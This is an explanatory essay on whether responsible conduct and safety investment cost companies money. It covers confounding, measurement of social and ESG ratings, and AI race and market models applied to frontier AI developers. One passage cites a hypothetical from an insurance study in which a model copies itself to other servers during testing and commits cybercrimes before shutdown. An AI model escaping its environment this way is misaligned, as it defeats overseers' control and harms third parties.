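# Does responsible conduct cost companies money? The evidence, and how to test it for safety investment in frontier AI

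## What the question asks

Researchers in management, economics and finance have studied for about fifty years whether companies that behave responsibly make more or less money than others, mostly by comparing a score of each company's conduct towards workers, customers, communities and the environment with its profit or share price. The answer matters to investors. According to Berchicci and King's *Evidence on Social and Financial Performance* (2020), funds that screen companies for social performance hold more than $30 trillion, almost 30% of all professionally managed assets. A newer version of the question is whether frontier AI developers fall behind their rivals if they put more money, computing power, staff or time into making their models less likely to do harm. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

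### Two companies

Suppose two chemical manufacturers are similar in size. Company A spends $20 million a year on safety (inspectors, training, shutdowns for maintenance) and makes a profit of $110 million. Company B spends $4 million and makes $78 million. These figures don't show that Company B would earn more if it spent more on safety, because they are also consistent with safety spending losing money.

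Suppose Company A has good managers and Company B has ordinary ones. Good managers waste less and keep skilled staff, so if neither company spent anything on safety, Company A would earn $120 million and Company B would earn $80 million. Good managers also read the inspection reports and act on them, so they spend more on safety. Each million spent on safety prevents accidents that would have cost the company half a million, so it lowers profit by half a million. Company A spends $20 million and earns 120 − (0.5 × 20) = $110 million, while Company B spends $4 million and earns 80 − (0.5 × 4) = $78 million, as observed. Company A's managers put it $40 million ahead, and its extra safety spending reduces that lead by $8 million. If Company B copied Company A's safety budget but kept its own managers, its profit would fall to $70 million.

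Looking at more companies does not help by itself. Suppose the industry has ten well-managed companies and ten ordinary ones, and eight of the well-managed companies choose the larger safety budget but only two of the ordinary ones do.

| | Profit with $20m safety budget | Profit with $4m safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| Good managers | $110m (8 companies) | $118m (2 companies) |
| Ordinary managers | $70m (2 companies) | $78m (8 companies) |
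| Average of the column | $102m | $86m |

A researcher who saw only the averages would find that the big spenders earn $16 million more on $16 million of extra spending, an apparent gain of a dollar for every dollar spent. The true effect is a loss of fifty cents per dollar, as a comparison within either of the upper rows shows. The gap between the averages is the effect of the spending (−8) plus the effect of good management (+40) times the difference in the share of good managers between the two columns (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6), or −8 + 24 = +16. Adding a thousand companies in the same proportions would make the +16 more precise without correcting its sign.

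Management in this example is a confounder, a third factor that affects both conduct and profit. It creates a correlation between them even if conduct has no effect on profit.

### Two terms and four questions

Researchers call the conduct side of the comparison corporate social performance. Much later work relies on the definition in Wood's *Corporate Social Performance Revisited* (1991), which covers the principles behind a company's dealings with society, the processes by which it responds to social demands, and the policies, programmes and observable results that follow. Wood argued that every company has a social performance, including those that perform poorly. She also separated motives from results, since a company can do good for bad reasons or mean well and achieve little. In practice, the term means how responsibly a company behaves, as scored by some measure, and safety investment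 is one part of it.

Some researchers measure corporate financial performance from a company's accounts, for instance as return on assets (profit divided by the value of everything the company owns). Others use market value, share returns or whether the company survives.

Together, the two terms cover at least four different questions. People often answer one and believe they have answered another.

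The question "Are responsible companies more profitable?" is descriptive, and for Companies A and B the answer is yes. That answer helps someone guess which of two unfamiliar companies earns more, because a large safety budget is a sign of higher profits, whatever the reason.

Do the shares of responsible companies return more? They may not, even if the companies are more profitable, because investors pay more for a share when they expect higher profits. Suppose investors value both manufacturers at ten times their annual profit. All of Company A then costs $1,100 million and all of Company B costs $780 million. Either one earns its owner ten cents a year on each dollar invested, so Company A's higher profit doesn't give its buyer a higher return.

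The question is whether becoming more responsible causes a company's profit to change. Answering it means comparing the company's profit in the same year under two safety budgets. The company has only one of those budgets, so researchers have to estimate its profit under the other from different companies or different years. In the example, becoming more responsible lowers profit by $8 million, although the responsible companies earn more on average.

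Does becoming more responsible change a company's position against its rivals? Competitive position means standing relative to rivals in sales, market share, product capability, talent or access to capital, and it does not always move with profit. A company might give up some profit but improve its position because cautious buyers or sought-after engineers prefer it. The answer also depends on what rivals do. If a regulator makes both manufacturers spend another $16 million on safety, each loses $8 million and neither gains on the other. If Company A alone spends more and Company B uses what it saves to cut prices, Company A may lose customers on top of the direct cost. *The Corporate Social Performance--Financial Performance Link* (Waddock and Graves, 1997) illustrates the argument for a competitive disadvantage with a company that buys pollution control equipment when its competitors do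 not. If the competitors bought it too, the disadvantage would mostly disappear.

### Confounding and reverse causation

The hardest part is getting from the descriptive question to the causal one. In the invented industry, it was enough to compare companies with equally good managers. Real researchers first need a measure of management, and Graves and Waddock (1999), in *A Look at the Financial-Social Performance Nexus*, show how awkward that is. They took social scores for large American companies from the rating firm Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini and scores for quality of management from *Fortune* magazine's data on corporate reputation. They then calculated correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation in which both quantities rise together, and 0 means no straight-line relation. The management score had a correlation of 0.52 with shareholders' returns over ten years and of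 0.29 with the social score. The social score and the ten-year return had a correlation of only 0.09.

Multiplying the first two figures gives 0.15. In a simple linear model, management's effect on both responsibility and returns would therefore be enough to produce a stronger link between them than the one in the data. The regressions are consistent with this. Before Graves and Waddock allowed for management, a higher social score went with higher ten-year returns and higher return on equity (profit divided by the owners' stake). Once they allowed for it, the link with ten-year returns turned negative and the link with return on equity disappeared.

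They were right not to conclude that responsibility costs money. Three of the eight items in the *Fortune* index are financial, such as a company's soundness and its value as a long-term investment, so the index may largely measure profit. If a study of profit controls for a proxy for profit, almost nothing else will appear to matter. Leaving management out of the analysis risks attributing its effect to responsibility, but controlling for it with a measure contaminated by profit risks hiding a real effect of responsibility.

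The confounding also differs by type of conduct. TIAS's *Quality of management is related to stakeholder relations* (2008) summarizes another study by the same two researchers. In all four of their models, quality of management was associated with good treatment of employees and with good products, but in none was it associated with treatment of the environment. Spending on research and development may be another confounder. According to Berchicci and King, McWilliams and Siegel argued in 2000 that this spending also influences financial performance and may be correlated with social performance, so leaving it out could bias the estimate.

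Reverse causation is a separate problem. Even without a third factor, profit may pay for responsible conduct that does nothing for profit. Waddock and Graves call this the slack resources theory, where slack means spare money. They set it against a "good management" theory, in which attention to employees, customers and communities improves results. To separate the two, they related 469 companies' profits in 1989 to their social scores in 1990, and those scores to profits in 1991. Both links were positive on most of their measures, and they suggested that a "virtuous circle" might be at work.

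Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose some companies earn a lot every year and others earn little, and each gives its safety department 5% of the previous year's profit. The more profitable companies will have high safety spending in 1990 and high profits in 1991, even if the spending contributes nothing to profit. Waddock and Graves controlled for size, debt and industry, but those controls don't remove lasting differences in profitability between companies.

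Some direct evidence that money can drive safety comes from airlines. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed thirty-five large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profitability went with more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. Rose argues that finances affect safety, but the correlation alone could equally be read as evidence that safe airlines earn more. The effect of profit may also not be linear. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes an analysis of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, in which airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in their recent past. A researcher who controls for profit as if each extra dollar had the same effect on safety would therefore remove only part of its influence.

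Boncori found that managers of industrial companies in the S&P 500 used spare money to extend their work on social issues and social conditions, but not to reduce environmental damage. So reverse causation could explain much of the link for the social part of a responsibility score and very little for the environmental part.

### Who gains from the spending

In the chemical example, each $1 million spent on safety saved the company $500,000, but the example didn't count savings to anyone else. Suppose the same $1 million prevents $3 million of harm: $500,000 in repairs and lost output at the plant, and $2.5 million in illness and damage among people who live downwind. Society as a whole then gains $2 million, even though the company loses $500,000.

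A safety measure costs *c* and prevents harm *h*, of which the company would have borne a share *s* itself. The measure pays for itself when *s* × *h* is greater than *c*, and it is worth doing for society whenever *h* is greater than *c*. With a cost of 1 and a harm of 3, the company comes out ahead only if it would have borne more than a third of the harm, and here it would have borne a sixth. The hard trade-off arises when *h* is greater than *c* but *s* × *h* is less than *c*, because the measure is then good for society and bad for the company. When *s* × *h* is greater than *c*, there is no such trade-off, and a manager who skips the measure is making an ordinary business mistake.

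The net cost of safety to a company depends largely on who would be hurt in an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic study of insurance for frontier AI, separates product accidents, which harm a company's customers, from accidents that harm third parties. Customers who can see that a product is safer may pay more for it, so the company recovers some of the cost. The less they can see, the further the company's care tends to fall below the efficient level. Third parties don't pay the company for protecting them. Legal liability can give it a financial reason to do so, but only up to the value of its assets, which the damage from a very large accident can exceed. One of the study's AI examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Because the model had not yet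 been sold, it had no customers who could have paid for the precautions.

Even a company's business partners may not pay it the full value of its safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In this market model, the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not collect all the value its investment creates. The competing firms, however, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

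The distinction also limits what one can learn from companies in general. Vishwanathan's *Theoretically meaningful but economically unsustainable* describes settings in which firms practise social responsibility because it benefits them, for example by setting them apart from competitors or building goodwill in case of a future scandal. If managers mostly choose conduct they expect to be profitable, a study of what companies do will include a lot of profitable conduct and may provide little evidence about a costly precaution whose benefits go to strangers.

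The question matters in practice for frontier AI developers because they justify keeping or dropping safety commitments by what they expect rivals to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had eased its scaling policy and would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Such expectations can change conduct before anyone has measured what caution costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how developers who all value safety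 may still deploy earlier and evaluate less because each expects the others to do so, though it notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome. A developer that misjudges the cost of a precaution may give it up needlessly or, if it underestimates the cost, make a promise that it later abandons.

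## What theory predicts about the cost of responsible conduct

Theories disagree on whether responsible conduct costs a company money, partly because some predict what responsible companies earn on average and others predict how spending one more dollar on responsible conduct changes a single company's profit. The best-known models of AI development describe a contest that only one team can win.

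### Spending the owners' money

The argument about whom a company should serve is older than the research on profit. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces it to an exchange between Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd in the *Harvard Law Review* in the early 1930s. The economist Milton Friedman later made the most famous case that responsible conduct costs companies money.

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) starts from the fact that an executive works for the company's owners, who usually want to make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. Friedman argues that any "social responsibility" beyond serving them must sometimes require the executive to act against their interest. His examples are holding down a price to fight inflation, cutting pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, and hiring less qualified workers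 to reduce poverty. The executive then spends other people's money: the owners' if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, the employees' if wages fall. Friedman compares this to a tax that nobody voted for. He also doubts that someone who is good at running a company knows how to reduce inflation.

Much of this is political philosophy, and the cost is partly a matter of definition. Friedman counts spending as real social responsibility only if it goes against the owners' interest. He accepts that a large employer in a small town may gain by paying for local amenities, because they attract workers and may reduce wages and theft. He regards the label "social responsibility" as window dressing in such cases, but doesn't object to the spending. A responsibility score includes both kinds of spending, so his essay doesn't imply that companies with high scores earn less.

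Friedman expects owners to fire executives who give away the owners' money, and customers and workers to leave for less scrupulous companies. Costly responsible conduct should therefore be most common where owners have little control over managers and companies have few rivals, and owners should gain when they regain control. None of the other theories makes that prediction. If competition also removes costly conduct quickly, researchers will have even less of it to study.

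Friedman allows that some owners, such as the founders of a charitable hospital, want something other than profit. These owners choose to give up profit in exchange for what they want.

### Gains through trust, rules and reputation

The usual argument that responsible conduct benefits companies financially comes from stakeholder theory. In *Strategic Management* (1984), R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect a company's objectives or be affected by its pursuit of them. *Instrumental Stakeholder Theory* (1995), by Thomas Jones, explains how the financial benefit could arise. Contracts can't cover every event, so people who distrust a company spend money protecting themselves from it, and the company spends money watching them. A company with a reputation for keeping its word avoids some of these costs. Its suppliers might ship before payment, for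 example, and its engineers might report a fault early because they don't expect to be blamed.

If this is right, the gain should appear in particular relationships, as lower staff turnover, better credit terms or fewer disputes, before it appears in profit. It should also be largest where the company depends on people it cannot easily replace or monitor, such as AI researchers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes frontier developers attracting talent with ever-growing pay packages. A developer whose caution persuaded researchers to accept lower pay would recover part of what the caution cost.

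Freeman's definition of a stakeholder covers more people than Jones's mechanism does. A stranger whom a company's product might injure is a stakeholder but doesn't lend to the company, work for it or buy from it, so the company saves little by earning the stranger's trust. Where the mechanism applies, it is close to Friedman's small-town example. *Who is Milton Friedman*, a textbook chapter from Boise State, says the differences between Friedman's view and stakeholder theory may be exaggerated, which seems correct as far as profit is concerned.

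The Porter hypothesis concerns regulation rather than voluntary conduct. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that well-designed environmental standards can prompt innovations whose benefits partly offset, and sometimes exceed, the cost of compliance. Pollution is often wasted material that the company has paid for, and a rule makes managers look for the waste. The hypothesis predicts that gains follow regulation after a delay, come from new processes or products, and are larger when the rule specifies a result and lets the company choose the method.

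In *Tightening Environmental Standards*, published the same year, Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected that a company seeking profit already has a reason to find profitable changes, so a binding rule should normally reduce its profit. The hypothesis therefore holds only if something stops companies from finding the savings themselves, such as managers having too little time to look. That explanation may be plausible for a leaking pipe, but it is less plausible for a precaution whose main effect is to delay a product.

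Paul Godfrey's *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (2005) treats good works as a kind of insurance. When a company does harm, the public has to judge whether it was malicious, careless or unlucky, and a record of good conduct makes a kinder judgement more likely. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on goodwill and has a 5% chance each year of a scandal, which would cost $100 million without the goodwill and $50 million with it. The expected saving is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million a year, so the spending pays on average, but in any year without a scandal it looks like a $2 million loss. About 77% of such companies would go five years without a scandal, and in a study that happened to cover only those companies, goodwill would appear to lose money.

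The insurance argument thus predicts that responsible conduct costs a company money in quiet years and benefits it in a crisis. It also favors looking responsible, which may not be the same as reducing harm. A donation to the local school, for example, lowers the company's losses after an accident but, unlike a safer valve, doesn't make an accident less likely.

### Why responsible companies might earn the same as others

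Abagail McWilliams and Donald Siegel argued in *Corporate Social Responsibility* (2001) that companies treat responsibility like any other product feature that some buyers want and that costs money to supply. Suppose one group of paint makers produces ordinary paint for $8 a tin and sells it for $10. Another group uses a cleaner process that costs $9 a tin, and some buyers will pay $11.50 for its paint. The clean producers make $2.50 a tin while the ordinary producers make $2, so ordinary producers start to switch. The price of clean paint falls as more of it reaches the market, and the switching stops when it sells for $11 and both groups make $2 a tin.

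McWilliams and Siegel predict no link between responsibility and profit across companies. They also expect the amount of responsibility to vary with the market, for instance with buyers' income and with advertising that tells buyers about a product's responsible features.

A company can lose profit by adding more responsibility even if more and less responsible companies earn the same. If a clean producer adopts a further measure that costs $1 a tin, and buyers will pay only 40 cents more for it, its profit falls by 60 cents a tin. In this theory, each company has a most profitable level of responsibility and earns less if it moves away from that level in either direction. A study could therefore find no difference in profit between companies even though any one of them would earn less by going further than its customers will pay for.

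The argument also depends on ordinary producers being able to copy the cleaner process. If they can't, for example because of a patent, the clean producers keep their extra 50 cents.

### A race that the safest team tends to lose

Models of AI races leave out customers and consider only the rivalry between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

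A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds if *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But the cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

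Both teams would be better off at complete safety (a level of 1) than at a safety level of 0.5. Each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. But if one team stays at 1 and the other drops to 0.9, the less safe team wins 59.5% of the time and expects about 0.54, so complete safety doesn't last.

The general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and the result is sensitive to each term.

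| Case, with no information about capability | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Five teams instead of two | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 1 | 0% |
| *µ* = 2, so that capability matters more | 1 | 0% |

Knowing who is ahead can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.4, and it would prefer a 40% chance of success to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the other team could win only by taking no precautions at all. The leader then wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

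The model separates a loss of competitive position from a loss of expected payoff. If two uninformed teams again start at 0.5 and one raises its safety level to 0.6, that team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 40.5%. Its expected payoff falls only from 0.25 to 0.243, because its wins are safer. A developer that measured only its competitive position would overstate how much it lost by being more cautious.

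Armstrong and colleagues subtract *s* from *c*, which assumes that safety slows a developer down, so none of these results is evidence that it does. It is also unclear how much enmity real developers feel. Felstead quotes a commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. A team that meant this would have an *e* near zero and, in the model, almost no reason to cut safety.

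### Safety that wins sales

Tsoy reaches a different result about competition because safety in this model can help a firm sell more, whereas in the race model it slows a team down. The competing firms, which build products on the provider's language model, might be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots could give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each such accident costs the agency money through lost reputation or a penalty, so safety training lowers the agency's cost per sale and allows it to sell more.

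Competition then pushes the agencies to invest more than would be best for them as a group. Suppose there are two agencies whose services are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). No customer would pay more than $1 for a unit, each unit costs either agency 25 cents, and the market is large enough for each agency to make a $90 million profit. If safety training lowers one agency's cost to 24 cents, its profit rises by about $3.2 million under the model's formulas. Its rival loses sales and about $0.8 million in profit, so the two together gain only $2.4 million. Either agency would therefore pay up to $3.2 million for an improvement worth $2.4 million to the industry.

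A level of safety above the one that maximises industry profit is not necessarily too high, because industry profit excludes customers' welfare. Even Tsoy's broader measure of market welfare excludes the direct harm that accidents do to customers. In the model, adding agencies lowers each one's profit and can lower the total amount of safety training that goes into each product, so more competition does not always produce more safety.

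The provider has the opposite problem. It earns money from safety only by charging the agencies more, and it negotiates the fee with each of them separately. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $6 million and be worth $10 million to the agencies. If bargaining gives the provider half the value, it would receive only $5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it another $2 million, but separate bargaining doesn't produce that payment. A provider with many customers may still invest a great deal, because the same work benefits all of them.

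Regulation can therefore raise profits even when nobody has overlooked a saving, unlike in the Porter hypothesis. As long as the agencies still do some safety training themselves, a moderate minimum standard for the provider raises the industry's total profit. The standard makes the provider do work that the agencies would together have been willing to pay for, although the provider itself earns less.

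A frontier AI developer is in the provider's position, so the more encouraging half of Tsoy's result applies to its customers. The main model has only one provider, so it can't show what happens when developers compete. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful.

The first exclusion matters because a travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but gains almost nothing from a precaution that lowers a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm to people who have never used the chatbot. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, gives two more reasons why an AI developer may recover less than its safety work is worth. Safety research often benefits rivals that didn't pay for it, and a disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole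 industry's reputation, including that of careful developers.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to represent a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

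The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

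Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that players would choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players did not. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the average share of unsafe choices was 55.8% at a maximum of 60% and 56.4% at a maximum of 90%. It was 64.0% in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing that players didn't behave as their original model predicted. One figure caption reverses the direction of that difference, but the averages and test statistics show that unsafe choices were most common at the lowest risk. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices.

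The size of the prize may help explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses safe, a player who also always chooses safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses unsafe once wins outright and, even with the 90% maximum, has only a 10% risk of a setback, so expected earnings are about 99 points. Because a half-step lead is worth so much, players still have a strong reason to choose unsafe once, even when the penalty for choosing it every round is much larger.

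The finding in the paper's title comes from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players responded to each other. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, those further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe, but the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the regression leaves out the player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

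The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a competitor and no comparison group developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant and that their regressions don't isolate the effect of one player's choice on the next, but they still recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, as it does in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model that Han co-wrote. Both leave out the case that worries people most about AI, in which an accident harms someone other than the risk-taker.

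### What decides the sign

Whether a precaution pays depends mainly on whether buyers can see it, who would have borne the harm, and how much being first is worth. Under the earlier condition, a precaution pays when *s* × *h* exceeds its cost *c*, where *h* is the harm prevented and *s* is the share of it that the company would have borne (not the safety level in the race model). That condition leaves out *v*, the extra revenue from buyers who notice the precaution, and *d* × *F*, the fall in the company's chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. With both included, the precaution pays when *v* + (*s* × *h*) is greater than *c* + (*d* × *F*).

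Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $20 million and prevents $300 million of expected harm, one-twentieth of which the developer would have paid for. Buyers who can see the precaution will pay $20 million more. The precaution also delays the release, which lowers the developer's chance of being first by two percentage points, and being first is worth $500 million.

| Case | Gain to the developer | Cost to the developer | Net |
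|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 20 + 15 | 20 + 10 | +$5m |
| Buyers can't see the precaution | 0 + 15 | 20 + 10 | −$15m |
| All the harm would fall on others | 20 + 0 | 20 + 10 | −$10m |
| Being first is worth $5 billion | 20 + 15 | 20 + 100 | −$85m |

The precaution prevents the same $300 million of harm in every row. The figures are invented, but they show how easily its effect on profit can change sign. They also show why a result from an industry with visible products and no large reward for winning may not carry over to frontier AI.

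Harm that everyone shares weakens the incentive further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and a catastrophe would hit every player. It finds that players deploy early however large the catastrophe is. One possible reason is that a developer can't prevent the disaster by waiting if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, so the shared harm gives it no reason to wait.

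The value of being first is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that hurries takes on extra risk and also faces a faster rival.

If every developer took the precaution in the last row at the same time, nobody's chance of being first would change, so the $100 million cost would disappear and the −$85 million would become +$15 million. Agreeing to do that is hard. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust law may deter developers from beneficial cooperation on safety. In a model of rivalry between great powers, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that a leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, this works only if the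 gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

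## How responsible conduct and financial performance are measured

To test any of these theories, a researcher needs to score each company's conduct and financial performance. Rating firms combine dozens of judgements into a single conduct score. The financial score depends on which line of the accounts the researcher picks, since the same company can show a huge loss on one line and a modest gain on another.

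### From strengths and concerns to a score

Much of the older research, including Waddock and Graves's, uses scores from Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini (KLD). In the version of the data that most later studies use, KLD's analysts checked each company against a list of yes-or-no items. These were grouped into strengths and concerns under headings such as employee relations, environment, community and product. Under employee relations, for example, sharing profits with staff was a strength, and a large fine for breaking workplace safety rules was a concern.

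Researchers usually subtract the concerns from the strengths. Suppose the analysts recorded the following for two companies.

| | Employee relations | Environment | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | 3 strengths, 0 concerns | 0 strengths, 2 concerns | 1 strength, 0 concerns |
| Food company | 1 strength, 1 concern | 2 strengths, 1 concern | 0 strengths, 0 concerns |

If every item counts equally, the carmaker scores 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 and the food company scores 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. If environmental items count three times as much as the others, the carmaker drops to −2 and the food company rises to 3.

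Researchers can't determine the right weights from the data, and they have chosen different ones. Berchicci and King describe the choices in several influential studies. Waddock and Graves gave more weight to the issues they considered more important, Hull and Rothenberg gave more weight to issues with more subcategories, and Barnett and Salomon weighted all issues equally. McWilliams and Siegel recorded only whether a company qualified for the Domini Social Index, a list of companies for socially minded investors, so a company that barely qualified counted the same as the best one. These choices can change the estimated link between responsible conduct and profit.

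Subtraction also discards information. The food company has one strength and one concern in employee relations, so it scores zero, the same as a company about which the analysts found nothing.

A bigger difficulty is that the items mix policies, spending and outcomes. A pollution-prevention programme is a policy, profit sharing is spending, and a safety fine is an outcome. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, checked KLD's environmental items against records of pollution and regulatory violations. The concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well and were slightly linked to later pollution and violations. The strengths didn't accurately predict later pollution or violations.

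Outcome items, such as fines, can bias a study of profit. A fine lowers both a company's score and its profit, which creates a positive link between the two even if the safety spending that would have avoided the fine costs more than the fine.

### Why rating firms disagree

KLD's many successors sell ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six raters, including KLD. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so an investor who switched raters would often get a different list of responsible companies.

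To find out why, they sorted the raters' several hundred indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope, where one rater counts something another leaves out, such as lobbying, accounted for 38%. Differences in how much weight raters gave each category accounted for only 6%. The remaining 56% came from measurement, where two raters assess the same category but reach different results. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases that workers bring.

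Researchers with access to the raters' indicators can change the weights, but this removes little of the disagreement if the raters assess the same conduct differently.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced how it scored the company in particular categories. This could greatly affect research on profit, though they did not show that it does. If analysts think well of a company partly because it is profitable, its profit may raise its score for conduct unrelated to profit. The *Fortune* management ratings that Graves and Waddock used have a similar problem.

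### What random error does to an estimate

Even if a rater is unbiased, random errors make the effect of responsible conduct on profit look smaller than it is. If each extra point of responsible conduct raises a company's profit by $1 million, and a rater overstates or understates each company's conduct by 10 points at random, the estimated effect will on average be less than $1 million per point.

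| Company | True conduct | Rater's error | Published score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −10 | 30 | $40m |
| 2 | 40 | +10 | 50 | $40m |
| 3 | 60 | −10 | 50 | $60m |
| 4 | 60 | +10 | 70 | $60m |

The published scores run from 30 to 70, and profit rises by only $20 million over those 40 points. A researcher fitting a straight line would conclude that a point of responsibility is worth $500,000. That is half the true figure, because the error widens the spread of scores without changing any company's profit.

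In general, the estimate equals the true effect multiplied by *V*/(*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of true conduct (its average squared distance from the mean) and *E* is the variance of the errors. Both are 100 here, so the estimate is half the true effect, and a larger sample would not change that.

Comparing each company with itself in another year can make the problem much worse. Suppose true conduct moves 2 points up or down from one year to the next, while the rater makes a fresh 10-point error each year. The true changes have a variance of 4 and the errors in the changes have a variance of 200, so the multiplier is 4/204, or about 2%. An effect of $1 million a point would look like about $20,000 a point. If the rater repeats the same error every year, it cancels out, so a researcher needs to know which kind of error a rating contains.

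In a comparison this simple, random error doesn't turn a gain into a loss. But random error in measuring a confounder can leave a false result uncorrected. If a score for management quality is half noise, controlling for it removes only part of management's influence on profit, and the rest may appear in the regression as an effect of responsibility.

One remedy for random errors in ratings is to use several raters. In *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) kept only the part of one rater's score that other raters' scores predicted, since the others were unlikely to have made the same random mistake. The estimated links between scores and share returns became 2.6 times as large on average. The correction works only if the raters' errors are independent, so it can't remove a mistake they all make, such as giving high marks to any company that publishes a long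 sustainability report.

### Scores rewritten after the fact

The rating a researcher downloads for 2015 may differ from the one investors saw in 2015. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared copies of the same historical scores, downloaded on different dates from Refinitiv, a large data provider, and found that many had changed. Only the rewritten scores had a positive link with share returns.

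Rewriting old scores can unintentionally create a link between scores and returns. Suppose companies whose shares later did well and companies whose shares later did badly both had an average score of 50 in 2015. Five years later, the provider starts marking companies down for missing information and recalculates the old scores. If the successful companies have since had the money to fill gaps in their records, their 2015 average might rise to 55 while the others' average falls to 45. A researcher using the recalculated scores would find that companies with higher scores earned higher returns, but investors could not have earned those returns by following the ratings, because the two groups had the same average score in 2015.

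### Profit, market value, returns and survival

The financial side looks more objective, since companies publish audited accounts and markets publish prices. But the usual measures answer different questions.

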